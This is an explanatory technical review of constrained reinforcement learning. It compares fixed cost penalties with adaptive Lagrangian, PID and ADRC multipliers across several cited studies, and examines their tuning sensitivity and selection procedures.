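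These results suggest that an automatic update does not always find the best policy for the limit the designer sets. The update brings the cost near that limit, but the agent's return at that cost also depends on how well the training went.

### Was the fixed weight really fixed?

In earlier sections, a fixed-penalty baseline is an ordinary algorithm trained on r − λc. The agents in this sweep differed from that in two ways, and the second could matter a great deal.

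The experiments used the Lagrangian version of PPO from OmniSafe, with the multiplier λ held constant. That code applies λ to the advantages and divides the result by 1 + λ. With perfect predictions, this leads to the same policy as subtracting the penalty from the reward.

Spoor and colleagues then added the gradient rescaling that Stooke and colleagues had proposed for multipliers that change during training. If g and b are the estimated effects of each policy parameter on reward and cost, the update follows

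> (1 − u)g − uβb, with u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = |g| / |b|

The algorithm recalculates β during training. In the original units, the weight on cost is λβ, so it changes whenever β does, even if λ stays the same.

In the speed-and-steering example, the reward gradient is 3 for speed and 4 for steering, so its length is 5. The cost gradient has a length of 10, so β is 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the weight in the original units is 0.3, the weight that holds the robot's speed steady.

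Now suppose the steering becomes as good as it can be, so that only speed still affects the return. The reward gradient shrinks to 3 and β falls to 0.3. The same λ of 0.6 then gives a weight of 0.18, so the robot speeds up.

An ordinary penalty would eventually stop the robot from speeding up, because the gain from extra speed diminishes. With rescaling, β shrinks along with the gain, so the penalty shrinks too. If the gradients were exact, the robot would keep speeding up at any λ below 1 until more speed brought no further gain, and would slow down at any λ above 1 until cost could fall no further. Only a λ of exactly 1 could hold it at a speed in between.

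The real agents did show intermediate behaviour, probably because their gradients were noisy estimates. Noise keeps both gradients from shrinking to zero, so β changes less than it does in the example. The trade-off an agent reached may therefore have depended partly on how noisy its gradients were, which is odd for a penalty. This dependence might also help explain why results varied so much between seeds at the same weight.

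Rescaling probably hurts a fixed weight more than one that updates automatically. If β drifts and cost rises above the limit, a gradient or PID update raises the multiplier, whereas a fixed λ stays the same.

When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards in one navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10, training with rescaling followed nearly the same course each time. A sweep can therefore use one grid from 0.1 to 10 for both a navigation task with returns in the tens and a running task with returns in the thousands. Without rescaling, the team might have needed a different grid for each task.

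The study compares an automatically updated multiplier with a fixed one inside the same Lagrangian algorithm. This is a good test of whether updating the multiplier helps, but it doesn't show how well PPOCost, or any other agent trained on reward minus a constant penalty, would do after the same sweep.

### Help and handicaps in the comparison

The fixed weight had a large tuning advantage because it was chosen using 250 runs on the same task it was then tested on, whereas the published settings include no comparable search for the gradient update or PID. However, the final runs at the chosen weight were separate from the sweep, since the total of 2,480 runs counts them separately.

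However, the selection procedure wasted much of that advantage. The team had trained ten agents at each of 25 weights and could have picked the weight with the highest return among those whose cost was within the limit. Instead, it read a crossing point from a smoothed curve, and the chosen weight often missed the limit. The extra tuning and the poor selection have opposite effects on the results, and the published averages don't show which mattered more.

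PID was also at a disadvantage because Spoor and colleagues used one configuration everywhere, with K_P and K_I both set to 0.0001 and K_D set to zero. Without a derivative term, this is PI control, which they describe as the most common choice in practice.

The proportional term was also very weak. If the robot is 100 over its cost limit, the term adds only 0.01 to the multiplier. Because K_P and K_I are equal, that is no more than the integral term adds in a single update. Stooke and colleagues used far stronger proportional control to damp the oscillations of a four-legged robot, with K_P set to 1 and K_I to 0.01.

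Nearly equal coefficients worked well in the earlier speed-and-steering table, but the cost there completed a cycle in about eight updates. When a cycle takes much longer, a correction equal to one update's accumulation can't damp it much. The method the study labels PID is therefore close to an ordinary Lagrangian method with a small step size, and its six wins are weak evidence of what a well-tuned PID controller would achieve. The team lists the single configuration among the study's limitations.

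### A first look beyond PPO

The main results all come from PPO, which learns only from recent experience. Spoor and colleagues also ran a smaller sweep with SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which reuses stored experience and rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. They tried 15 weights between 0.1 and 10 with five seeds each, on the circle task only.

SAC's curve had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO got a better return for the same cost. The shape of the trade-off therefore depends partly on the algorithm, not just the task, and a weight that suits PPO may be wrong for SAC. The team calls these results preliminary, and they cover only one task with half the seeds. The difference could also come from SAC's settings, such as its very low policy learning rate of 0.000005.

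The SAC sweep contains only fixed weights. It provides no evidence on whether SAC would gain from an automatic update.

### What changed between October and March?

The October 2025 version was more favourable to automatic updates. It covered only the four navigation tasks, at a single cost limit of 25. The gradient update matched the best fixed weight on the circle and goal tasks and beat it on the button and push tasks. Spoor and colleagues concluded that automatic updates could match and sometimes exceed the performance of the optimal fixed weight, which they attributed to the very different course of training.

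Their explanation is plausible, because the multipliers in the October version started at 0.001, low enough for the agent to learn the task first. In the revised experiments they started at 1, where the rescaled reward and cost have equal influence. Training an agent at the optimal weight after a short period at a low one would have tested the explanation directly, but neither version describes such a run.

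The October sweep also used different weights, with a separate list of 25 for each task. In each list, 15 weights fell within a narrow range, from 0.03 to 0.7 on the circle task and from 4 to 7.5 on the goal task. These lists seem to have been chosen after finding out roughly where to search. The common grid in the revision is a fairer test of what a designer would see on a new task, though it has fewer weights in the useful ranges.

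In the October version, the team wrote that PID moved the stability problem elsewhere without solving it. The multiplier changed more steadily than under the gradient update, but the cost was still unstable near the limit. The team reached this judgement using the same weak proportional term as in the later results.

By March the conclusion had become that no method is consistently best, either across tasks or at different limits on the same task. This claim is better supported because it rests on twice as many tasks and four times as many combinations of task and limit. It also no longer implies that automatic updates generally match or beat a good fixed weight. It may slightly understate how well the automatic methods did, since one or the other won 13 of the 15 decided settings.

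The revision's main advice is to stop judging algorithms at a single cost limit. It recommends limits on both the steep and the flat parts of each curve:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 15, 40 |
| Button | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5, 400 |

The familiar limit of 25 isn't recommended for any task, although half of the study's own comparisons use it. The study tested the three methods on five of the 17 recommended combinations of task and limit: the push task at 10 and the four running tasks at 400. Hopper at 200 would be an especially good test because it falls in the flat middle of the curve, where an ordinary fixed penalty should have the most trouble.

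## What happened in other studies that tuned the fixed penalty?

Besides the 25-weight sweep, four other studies tested several penalties and described what they tried. The fixed penalty did well when agents crossed a grid of pits, had mixed results when they shared radio channels between vehicles, and mostly lost when they changed lanes on a motorway or adapted to unfamiliar tasks without retraining.

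### Where a fixed penalty did well

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty that, like P3O's, has no effect unless the cost exceeds the limit. The agent observes its total cost so far in the episode. When that total passes the limit, the agent loses λ times the whole total, and after that it loses λ times each new cost. With a limit of 2, an agent that ends the episode at a cost of 3 loses 3λ, and one that ends at 2 loses nothing.

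In Jiang and colleagues' GridWorld task, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid with 18 pits. It gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses a point at every step, and each pit adds between 1 and 1.5 to its cost. The cost limit of 2 allows about one pit per episode. They held λ at 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10 and averaged five runs at each value. The agents with λ at 1, 5 and 10 all earned high rewards within the limit, while a λ of 0.001 made little difference.

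The second task, Highway, puts a car in four lanes of traffic and limits how long it may speed in the rightmost lane. Only a λ of 1 did well. Heavier penalties pushed the agent towards keeping every episode under the limit, which is stricter than keeping the average under it. The sweep included no values between 0.001 and 1, so the useful range could extend well below 1 in both tasks.

In GridWorld, good values of the penalty weight λ span a tenfold range, which is wide compared with the ranges in earlier experiments. The delayed penalty helps to explain this, since a larger λ doesn't reduce the reward for an episode that stays within the limit. It does increase the penalty for exceeding the limit by accident, so in tasks with a lot of randomness, an agent with a large λ will still keep well away from the limit.

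The agent also had two safeguards besides the penalty. It picks only from actions whose predicted total cost is within the limit, and when its policy is unsafe, the update ignores reward and reduces cost, much like CPO's recovery step. These safeguards may have mattered a good deal in GridWorld. The start and the goal are in opposite corners of the bottom row, with six cells between them. Even if all six were pits, crossing them would add about 7.5 in cost on average, which at λ = 1 is equivalent to seven or eight extra steps. According to Jiang and colleagues, the safe path is far from the shortest one, so the penalty alone might not have justified the detour. In Highway, the action filter produced a safe, though overly cautious, policy without any penalty.

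The sweep compares fixed values only with one another. The main results used a penalty that starts at 2, falls by 5% whenever all recent episodes have stayed under the limit, and stops near 0.1 after 58 cuts. It can't rise again, so it isn't a Lagrangian multiplier. In GridWorld this version met the limit, while two constrained algorithms that turn the episode limit into limits on individual decisions did not, and one of them incurred more than twice the permitted cost.

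The later conference version, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues), adds two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the Point and Car robots drive to goals under a cost limit of 15. The agent with the shrinking penalty met the limit and earned more reward than CUP and FOCOPS, which also met it. CPO earned about as much reward as the penalised agent but exceeded the limit. Only the penalised agent used SAC, so some of the difference may come from the learning algorithm.

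Jiang and colleagues also argue that raising their penalty always produces a feasible policy eventually, and that Lagrangian methods lack this property. This overstates the contrast, because with exact optimisation, a large enough ordinary penalty also selects the policy with the lowest cost, which is feasible if any policy is. The main difference is how much return the agent loses in reaching a feasible policy.

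The paper's example shows this. An agent has two risky routes, each with a return of 8 and a cost of 5, and a safe route with a return of 3 and a cost of 3. The average cost must not exceed 4, and the agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. The safe route scores higher than the risky ones once λ is above 2.5 with an ordinary penalty, or above 1 with the delayed penalty. Needing a larger λ isn't a drawback in itself, and both penalties lead to the same policy, with a return of 4 and an average cost of 3.4. (The paper gives the cost as 3.8, but its figures for the routes give 3.4.) The best policy, which neither penalty produces, is to take a risky route half the time, for a return of 5.5 at a cost of exactly 4.

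### Where the results were mixed

In *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications*, eight vehicles near an intersection each choose one of 14 radio channels and one of three power levels every 10 milliseconds. They earn reward for the data rate of their separate links to a roadside station. At most 10% of packets between vehicles may fail, and at most 3% of packets between vehicles on course to meet within 1.5 seconds. Other constraints limit channel use and set a minimum data rate. A vehicle can't receive a packet on a channel while transmitting on it.

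The adaptive method has a separate multiplier for each of the four limits. The team compared it with a fixed-penalty agent that had the same network and amount of training. The agent's coefficients, which came from the four-setting search described earlier, were 5 for failed packets, 2 for failures on urgent links, 1 for each of the other two limits, and 5 for a term that measures how likely neighbouring vehicles are to pick the same channel.

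After 500 training episodes on each of five seeds, the team tested both agents with and without a filter that repairs clashes between neighbours.

| Agent | Packets delivered, no filter | Packets delivered, with filter | Channel choices the filter changed | Seeds within all limits, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive multipliers | 66% | 92.2% | 46% | 5 of 5 |
| Tuned fixed penalty | 0% | 91.7% | 68% | 4 of 5 |

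With the filter, the two agents deliver almost the same number of packets, although the fixed-penalty agent relies on the filter much more. The difference of one seed means little, because a version of the adaptive agent trained for 2,000 episodes met the limits on all five seeds in one test but on only three when the team repeated the test with fresh episodes.

Without the filter, the fixed-penalty agent delivered no packets on any seed. This is strange because the agent loses reward for failed packets, and it probably happened because every vehicle chose the same channel. When the team removed the channel-clash term from the adaptive agents' training, all five settled on one channel and delivered no packets, even though their multipliers were still adapting.

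So the clash term seems to prevent the collapse, but the two agents use it differently. The adaptive agent includes it in the policy update, which can directly lower the probability that two neighbours pick the same channel. The fixed-penalty agent includes it in the reward, so it affects the policy only through a network that predicts future reward. This difference could explain the whole result, although the team describes adaptive pricing as the only difference in learning between the two agents. A fairer baseline would keep the clash term in the policy update with a constant weight.

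The size of the weights is a less likely explanation. The multiplier for failed packets starts at zero and rises by 0.05 times the excess failure rate after each episode. If 34% of packets failed throughout training, as they did in the final test, the multiplier would rise by 0.012 per episode and reach 6 after 500 episodes, compared with the fixed coefficient of 5.

*Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* also includes three other agents with fixed penalties, each built on a different learning algorithm. Their coefficients for the four limits were 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and they had no clash term. None collapsed, and after 2,000 episodes they delivered between 56% and 81% of packets without the filter, compared with 75% for the adaptive agent. With the filter, all three met the limits on every seed and delivered slightly more packets than the adaptive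 agent. One also earned about 5% more reward than the adaptive agent, though the filter changed 48% of its choices, compared with 42% of the adaptive agent's.

These agents differ from the adaptive one in too many ways to isolate the effect of the penalty, but they show that fixed coefficients can work on this task. They also cast doubt on the four-setting search. The search covered five coefficients, and trying every combination of just two values for each would have taken 32 settings. It ran for half as long as the final training, on one seed, and the setting it selected failed completely on all five test seeds without a filter. The study's list of training settings includes the adaptive method's step size and a cap of 25 on its multipliers, but not how the team chose them.

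### Where the fixed penalty lost

The largest search for a fixed penalty was in a study of motorway driving. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) trained a simulated car to choose whether to keep its lane, move left or move right. The reward was highest when the car drove at its desired speed. The car had to avoid unsafe lane changes, keep right when there was room, and make no more than two lane changes in ten seconds.

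Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each available action, called its Q-value. The team's constrained version excludes forbidden actions both when the car chooses an action and when the algorithm estimates the value of a future situation. The second exclusion matters because a route can look good only because of a forbidden action later on. In a small example, one branch leads to an unsafe path with a return of 3 and a safe path with a return of 1, while another branch leads to a safe path with a return of 2. An agent that checks the rules only when it acts takes the first branch and ends up with 1, while the constrained version finds the path with a return of 2.

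On this toy problem, an agent trained with a fixed, infinite penalty on the unsafe state also learns that path, but more slowly. Constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples with one misleading branch and up to 90% fewer with ten.

For the driving task, Kalweit and colleagues tested two kinds of fixed penalty, with 50 random configurations of weights for each. Each configuration's plotted result appears to be the mean of ten training runs, which would make 500 runs per kind of penalty, each half as long as the final training. Some configurations drove fast but often broke the rules, while others broke few rules but drove slowly. The team then chose the configuration with the fewest violations among those in which the car still changed lanes.

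In the final comparison, constrained Q-learning was the only method that obeyed every rule at every step, and it also drove fast. The cars trained with either penalty varied a lot from run to run and had far more violations. None of the 50 configurations tested for either penalty combined high speed with few violations, which is much stronger evidence than a failed search over three weights.

Part of the problem, though, was that the first penalty applied to legal overtaking. It subtracted a fixed amount for every lane change and another for every step spent outside the rightmost lane. Suppose a car that wants to drive at 30 metres per second is stuck behind a lorry at 24, so its reward is 0.8 per step instead of 1. If it would otherwise be stuck for ten steps, overtaking gains 2 points. Overtaking takes two lane changes and perhaps five steps in the next lane. If the penalty is 0.5 per lane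 change and 0.2 per step in that lane, it also comes to 2, and overtaking is no longer worthwhile.

Lowering the weights would bring back the overtaking, but it would also reduce the penalty for illegal weaving. The rule forbids only a third lane change within ten seconds, but the penalty for the third is the same as for the first. Penalizing violations directly would have been a better test.

The second penalty did target violations. It added λ times the square of the Q-value to the training loss whenever an action broke a rule. If the algorithm's target for a forbidden action is y, the total loss is smallest when

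> Q = y / (1 + λ)

A λ of 0.25 therefore lowers a Q-value of 50 to 40. If the best legal action has a Q-value of 49, a λ just above 0.02 is enough to make the car prefer the legal action. Much larger weights force the network to learn very different Q-values for similar actions, which may cause errors elsewhere. The team doesn't give the range it drew the weights from, so the search may have concentrated on weights that were too large.

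Kalweit and colleagues call this second baseline a Lagrangian method, but its weights stay constant during training. The experiment therefore compares two fixed penalties with an algorithm that removes forbidden actions, and provides no evidence about adaptive multipliers. The winning method also checks the rules whenever the car makes a decision. Both cars trained with penalties had that check only for unsafe lane changes and had to rely on what they had learned for the other two rules. Neither had any safety violations.

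The selection rule put them at a further disadvantage. Choosing the configuration with the fewest violations tends to select a slow car, which then scores worse on speed in the final comparison. A designer who could accept a few violations of the keep-right rule would have chosen a different one of the 50 configurations.

The other loss comes from a study that tuned both sides with a similar search. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on records of a teacher exploring and solving tasks. They then froze the network and gave it new tasks, where it could improve only by using the growing record of its own attempts. The tasks were finding a hidden goal in a grid (DarkRoom), driving to hidden goals with the Point and Car robots, and running with HalfCheetah and Ant under a hidden speed limit.

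Here the weight on cost acts after training. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the method changes the action probabilities as follows:

> new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 2, a λ of 0.3 lowers the probability of the second from 50% to 35%, and a λ of 1 lowers it to 12%. The adaptive version starts each new task with λ at zero and applies the Lagrangian update after every episode.

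Kwon and colleagues tried eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, on the training tasks. They kept the one with the lowest violation rate among those that did not clearly reduce return. No value passed this test for Car, so they took the one that came closest, 0.3. They also used the sweep to cap the adaptive multiplier at the largest value that kept at least 75% of the return. They chose the adaptive method's step size from three options in DarkRoom and used the same rule everywhere.

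The adaptive multiplier had a lower average cost than the fixed one in four of the five environments. In Ant, its cost and return were both higher. The selection rules explain much of this pattern. On the training tasks, the adaptive multiplier's average peaked between 25% and 46% of its cap, which gives the ranges in the third column below.

| Environment | Selected fixed multiplier | Range containing the adaptive multiplier's average peak | Which had the lower cost |
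|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 0.25–0.46 | Adaptive |
| Point | 1 | 7.5–13.8 | Adaptive |
| Car | 0.3 | 2.5–4.6 | Adaptive |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 2.5–4.6 | Adaptive |
| Ant | 10 | 7.5–13.8 | Fixed |

With Point, Car and HalfCheetah, the adaptive multiplier peaked at roughly 8 to 15 times the fixed one, so it would probably have led to a lower cost even if adapting had no benefit. A larger multiplier also tends to reduce return, so a lower cost alone doesn't show that the adaptive method is better. With Ant, the adaptive multiplier started at zero and peaked near the fixed value of 10, so it was probably below 10 much of the time. DarkRoom is the most informative test of adaptation, because the two multipliers were similar in size and the adaptive one still had the lower cost.

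The Ant results also show that reducing predicted cost doesn't always reduce actual cost. Compared with a multiplier held at zero, the adaptive one lowered the share of episodes over budget from 21% to 18%. But the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so episodes that went over budget exceeded it by about 12 on average instead of about 7. The network predicts only the cost of the next step, and an action with a low immediate cost can lead to higher costs later.

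Kwon and colleagues also tested the fixed multiplier under harder conditions than most studies do. Each test run had its own budget, from 1 to 15 in DarkRoom, but they used the same constant for all of them. The network's behaviour could still vary because it received the remaining budget as an input, but only the adaptive multiplier changed with the budget. The test tasks also differed from the training tasks used for the search. In DarkRoom and the driving tasks, for example, most of the test goals were near the edges instead of the centre. A designer who expects changes like these has a good reason to prefer an adaptive multiplier.

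### What the losing cases have in common

| Study | Search for the fixed penalty | How the team chose | Search for the other method | Result for the fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Five values on each of two tasks | Compared all five values | None described; same starting value and floor on both tasks | Did well at 1, 5 and 10 in GridWorld and at 1 in Highway; no direct test against a constrained algorithm |
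| *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* | Four settings, one seed | Rule not given with the search | Not given with the settings | Nearly level on delivery with the filter; lost without it |
| Kalweit and colleagues | 50 configurations for each of two penalties | Fewest violations, if the car still changed lanes | No penalty weights to choose | Lost |
| Kwon and colleagues | Eight values on training tasks | Lowest violation rate without a clear loss of return | Cap from the same eight values; step size from three | Higher cost in four environments; lower cost and return in Ant |

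In all three studies where the fixed penalty lost, it differed from the winning method in at least one way besides being constant. The radio agents received the clash term in different ways. The driving penalties competed with a method that could rule out actions directly. In three of Kwon and colleagues' environments, the adaptive multipliers became much larger than the fixed ones.

The driving and in-context studies also chose their penalties mainly by counting violations. Neither they nor the 25-weight sweep picked the penalty with the highest return among those that met the limit.

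The losing penalties also share a third feature: each had to handle several requirements at once, whether two driving rules, four communication limits, or a budget that changed from one run to the next. This is a real argument against them. Jiang and colleagues' penalty had one weight and one fixed limit per task, and trying five values of the weight was enough to find a good one. With four limits, trying five values of each weight would mean testing 625 combinations. A Lagrangian method avoids this search by updating each multiplier based on violations of its own limit, although its step sizes may still need tuning.

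## Is a penalty weight harder to tune than a constrained algorithm?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025, since revised) that a penalty weight is harder to tune. They urge designers to use constraints instead of fixed penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, and one of their main reasons is the work of finding a good penalty weight. Their tests use supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, with no agent or episodes. But the penalty and the Lagrangian update work the same way as in reinforcement learning, and the tests directly compare tuning the penalty weight with tuning the constrained algorithm.

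### Seven runs to shrink a network

The first test trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. The penalty is a coefficient times the fraction of connections still active. Ramirez and colleagues started with one coefficient that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly halved the gap between them on a logarithmic scale until the fraction came within one percentage point of 50%.

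| Run | Coefficient | Density | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

Citing earlier work, they write that a constrained method can solve the same problem in one run. They timed a constrained run at 8.3 minutes and a penalised one at 8.2, so the search for a penalty weight took about 57 minutes, while the constrained method would take about 8.

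The count of seven depends heavily on the stopping rule. Run 2 already met the limit, and its training accuracy was only 0.02 points below run 7's, though accuracy on new images, which the table doesn't give, might differ more. Run 7 is half a point over the limit and passes only because of the tolerance. A designer who wanted an accurate network within the limit could have stopped after two runs. The other five runs brought the density close to 50%, which is worth the extra training only when overshooting the requirement does real damage.

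### The same twenty numbers, used twice

Overshooting does cause harm in the second test. The model uses a straight line to separate 400 points, split equally between two classes. Its average predicted probability of the first class must be at least 70%, but only half the points belong to that class, so the requirement forces the model to make mistakes.

Ramirez and colleagues tested 20 numbers, first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for a multiplier that started at zero. The numbers were zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, each about 2.15 times the one before. None of the coefficients brought the probability within a percentage point of the 70% target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and 2.15 gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest missed it, including zero, which leaves the multiplier at zero.

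They concede in a footnote that a finer grid may well contain a coefficient between 1 and 2.15 that works. In nearly all their successful Lagrangian runs the multiplier ended at 1.83, which suggests that a fixed coefficient near that value would work. If the probability rises linearly with the logarithm of the coefficient between the two tested values, any coefficient from about 1.73 to 1.86 would work.

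That range is only about 8% wide, so the grid missed it, but bisection would find it quickly. Starting from the results at 1 and 2.15, the next two values to try are 1.47 and 1.78, and the second should work. A designer who had no idea of the right weight and started from 0.0001 and 100 would need about nine runs. A fairer summary of this test is therefore that the penalty weight takes about nine runs to tune, while the constrained algorithm takes one if the designer happens to pick one of its many good step sizes.

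Reinforcement learning is harder for both methods. Each update to the classifier used all 400 points, so its violation could be calculated exactly, and the points stayed the same as the model changed. An agent estimates its cost from a few episodes, and every change to its policy changes the data.

### Solving the wrong problem, or the right one badly

Ramirez and colleagues regard this as more than an ordinary difference in sensitivity, because changing a penalty weight changes the problem that training solves. Each weight sets a different trade-off, without reference to the limit. In a constrained algorithm, the limit defines the problem, and the multiplier's step size affects only how well training solves it.

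This argument has some merit. At a step size of 0.001, the classifier finished at 60%, well short of the 70% target, but its multiplier was still rising and more training would have helped. With a penalty coefficient of 1, more training would have brought the model no closer to the target. The difference matters less to someone with a fixed training budget, because both runs end with a model that breaks the requirement and have to be repeated with a different step size or coefficient.

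In their other example, no search can find a penalty coefficient that works. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, with x between 0 and π/2. Any coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which is stricter than necessary. The Lagrangian method found the right answer at every limit tested, but only after they added a proportional term to the update and gave it a large gain. With the plain update, x oscillated or got stuck at one end, so the simplest constrained method also fails here without an extra setting. The example is also less of a problem for penalties in reinforcement learning, where a random mixture of policies can produce results between the two extremes if the limit applies to average cost.

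Another argument for constrained algorithms is accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a safety requirement, as raising the limit does, but it can pass for routine tuning. That is a good reason to write the limit down, but designers can do that and still use penalties. For example, they can publish a limit of 25 and reject every penalised agent that exceeds it.

They also discuss objections to their own position. Penalties suit soft preferences, are easy to use and often give acceptable results, while constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. They answer that penalties generalise no better and only move the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation, from this criticism. Most importantly, they concede in their conclusion that constrained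 methods often don't work out of the box, and that the fixes for oscillation and noise add settings that may need tuning for every new problem.

### What can go wrong with a multiplier

A multiplier has its own settings to tune, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) includes a guide to them. According to the guide, a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation, and a low one slows convergence. A proportional gain that is too large also makes the multiplier oscillate, while one that is too small makes it sluggish. A poorly chosen derivative gain can make it too sensitive to noise or too slow to respond.

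Stooke and colleagues measured some of these effects, mainly in DoggoGoal2, a task in which a four-legged robot walks to goals among many obstacles. The cost limit was 50. They varied the integral gain K_I, the multiplier's step size, over a wide range and combined it with proportional gains K_P of 0, 0.25 and 1. They ran each combination four times.

Without the proportional term, raising K_I made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also lowered returns. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the swings shrank to the level of the noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high as long as K_I was below 0.1. K_I could therefore vary by a factor of about 1,000 and still give acceptable results.

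They repeated the sweep on an easy goal task for Point and on button tasks for Car and Doggo. They compared settings by adding up the amount by which cost exceeded the limit at every update. Adding the proportional term reduced this total on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

In the Doggo button task, a fast multiplier hurt returns. With a K_I of 0.1 and no proportional term, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the robot learned almost nothing about its task during some updates. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the robot could keep improving at every update.

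This result partly contradicts the advice in *Safety-Gymnasium*. A user who sees cost swinging and follows the guide will lower the learning rate, but in these experiments raising it made the swings in cost smaller. The two are consistent if the guide means swings in the multiplier, which did get worse when the learning rate was raised. Either way, a user who watches only the cost curve could easily change the learning rate in the wrong direction.

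A factor of 1,000 is far larger than the 8% range in the classification test, but that test had a stricter standard. The classifier had to come within a point of its target, while the robots only had to keep a fairly high return with smaller violations. The experiments also tested only two positive values of K_P, one four times the other, so they provide less evidence about how sensitive the results are to that gain.

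Without rescaling, the good range for K_I shifts with the size of the rewards, just as a good penalty weight does. But when that range spans a factor of 1,000, the same K_I can still work after the rewards change tenfold, which a narrow range wouldn't allow.

However, *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a method that shows the agent its remaining safety budget, reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after extensive tuning. On a car task, both had an average return of 2.91, with average costs of 13.7 and 16.7. On a robot-arm task called Reacher, none of the Lagrangian algorithms converged.

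### Newer updates bring more settings

Two studies from 2026 start from the claim that multipliers are hard to stabilise. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that PID gains are sensitive and rarely transfer between tasks, citing textbooks on industrial control. Their alternative, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), updates the multiplier using a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit, instead of using the fixed limit throughout. It also estimates the disturbances that affect cost so that the multiplier can compensate for them.

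ADRC had a lower violation rate than ordinary and PID multipliers in all eight comparisons, which covered two tasks and four learning algorithms. With PPO on RacecarGoal, for example, cost was over the limit for 81% of training with an ordinary multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. PID had a lower violation rate than the ordinary multiplier in seven of the eight comparisons.

ADRC calculates one of its gains from a bound that depends on how quickly the measured cost changes. The user still has to choose two other gains and the speed at which the target falls. The next table shows the results on RacecarGoal when Zhang and colleagues varied these settings.

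| Setting varied | Algorithm | Values tried | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on excess cost | PPO | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 70%, 33%, 20% |
| Gain on rate of change | TRPO | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 29%, 38%, 39% |
| Speed of the target | PPO | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 34%, 33%, 53%, 49%, 63% |
| Speed of the target | TRPO | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 34%, 29%, 31%, 41%, 39% |

They conclude that the method is robust because every value did better than PID, which had violation rates of 79% with PPO and 45% with TRPO. The method is robust in that sense, but a designer could get a violation rate of 70% or 20% depending on the first gain, a much bigger difference than the one between 70% and PID's 79%. The tables also compare up to five values of an ADRC setting with a single PID result, so they can't show whether a better-tuned PID controller would close the gap. Nor do the tables include returns,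 and an overly cautious agent can have a very low violation rate while earning little reward.

Some of the variation is probably chance. The violation rate for ADRC with PPO is 47% in the main comparison and 33% in the sensitivity tests, and for the ordinary multiplier with TRPO it is 64% in the main comparison and 87% in the sensitivity tests. Differences of ten points between neighbouring settings may therefore also be due to chance.

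The other study, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), deals with an even less stable kind of multiplier. Making every situation safe, and not just the average episode, requires a separate multiplier for each situation, which a neural network can supply. The paper explains why such networks oscillate more than a single multiplier does. A single multiplier already lags behind changes in the policy. In a network, raising the penalty near a hazard can also raise it in safe places that look similar. When the policy then stops visiting the hazard, the network can lose the high penalty it learned there.

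They reject PID control as a solution, writing that it adds settings and often does no better than the ordinary update. Their own method adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to violations, and trains the network towards a calculated target instead of adjusting it directly. This method also adds settings, because the user has to choose how quickly the quadratic penalty grows, where it stops growing, and how many policy updates to make between multiplier updates. The constrained algorithm therefore includes a penalty coefficient again, although the coefficient grows automatically.

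### One setting across eight tasks

Sensitivity matters less if the default settings usually work. The 25-weight study described earlier can test this because Spoor and colleagues used one configuration of each automatic method for all eight tasks and both cost limits. Dividing each method's average cost by the limit shows how close the cost was to the limit.

| Method | Settings tried | Average cost as a share of the limit, over 16 combinations |
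|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 25 on each task | 2% to 127% |
| Gradient update | 1 | 78% to 111% |
| PID | 1 | 41% to 275% |

The gradient update came close to the limit in all 16 combinations, with limits ranging from 10 to 400. It went over in four of them, by at most 11%. This is the closest reinforcement learning result to the fifteen good step sizes in the classification test, and it's strong evidence that an ordinary multiplier can reach a cost limit without a new search for each task.

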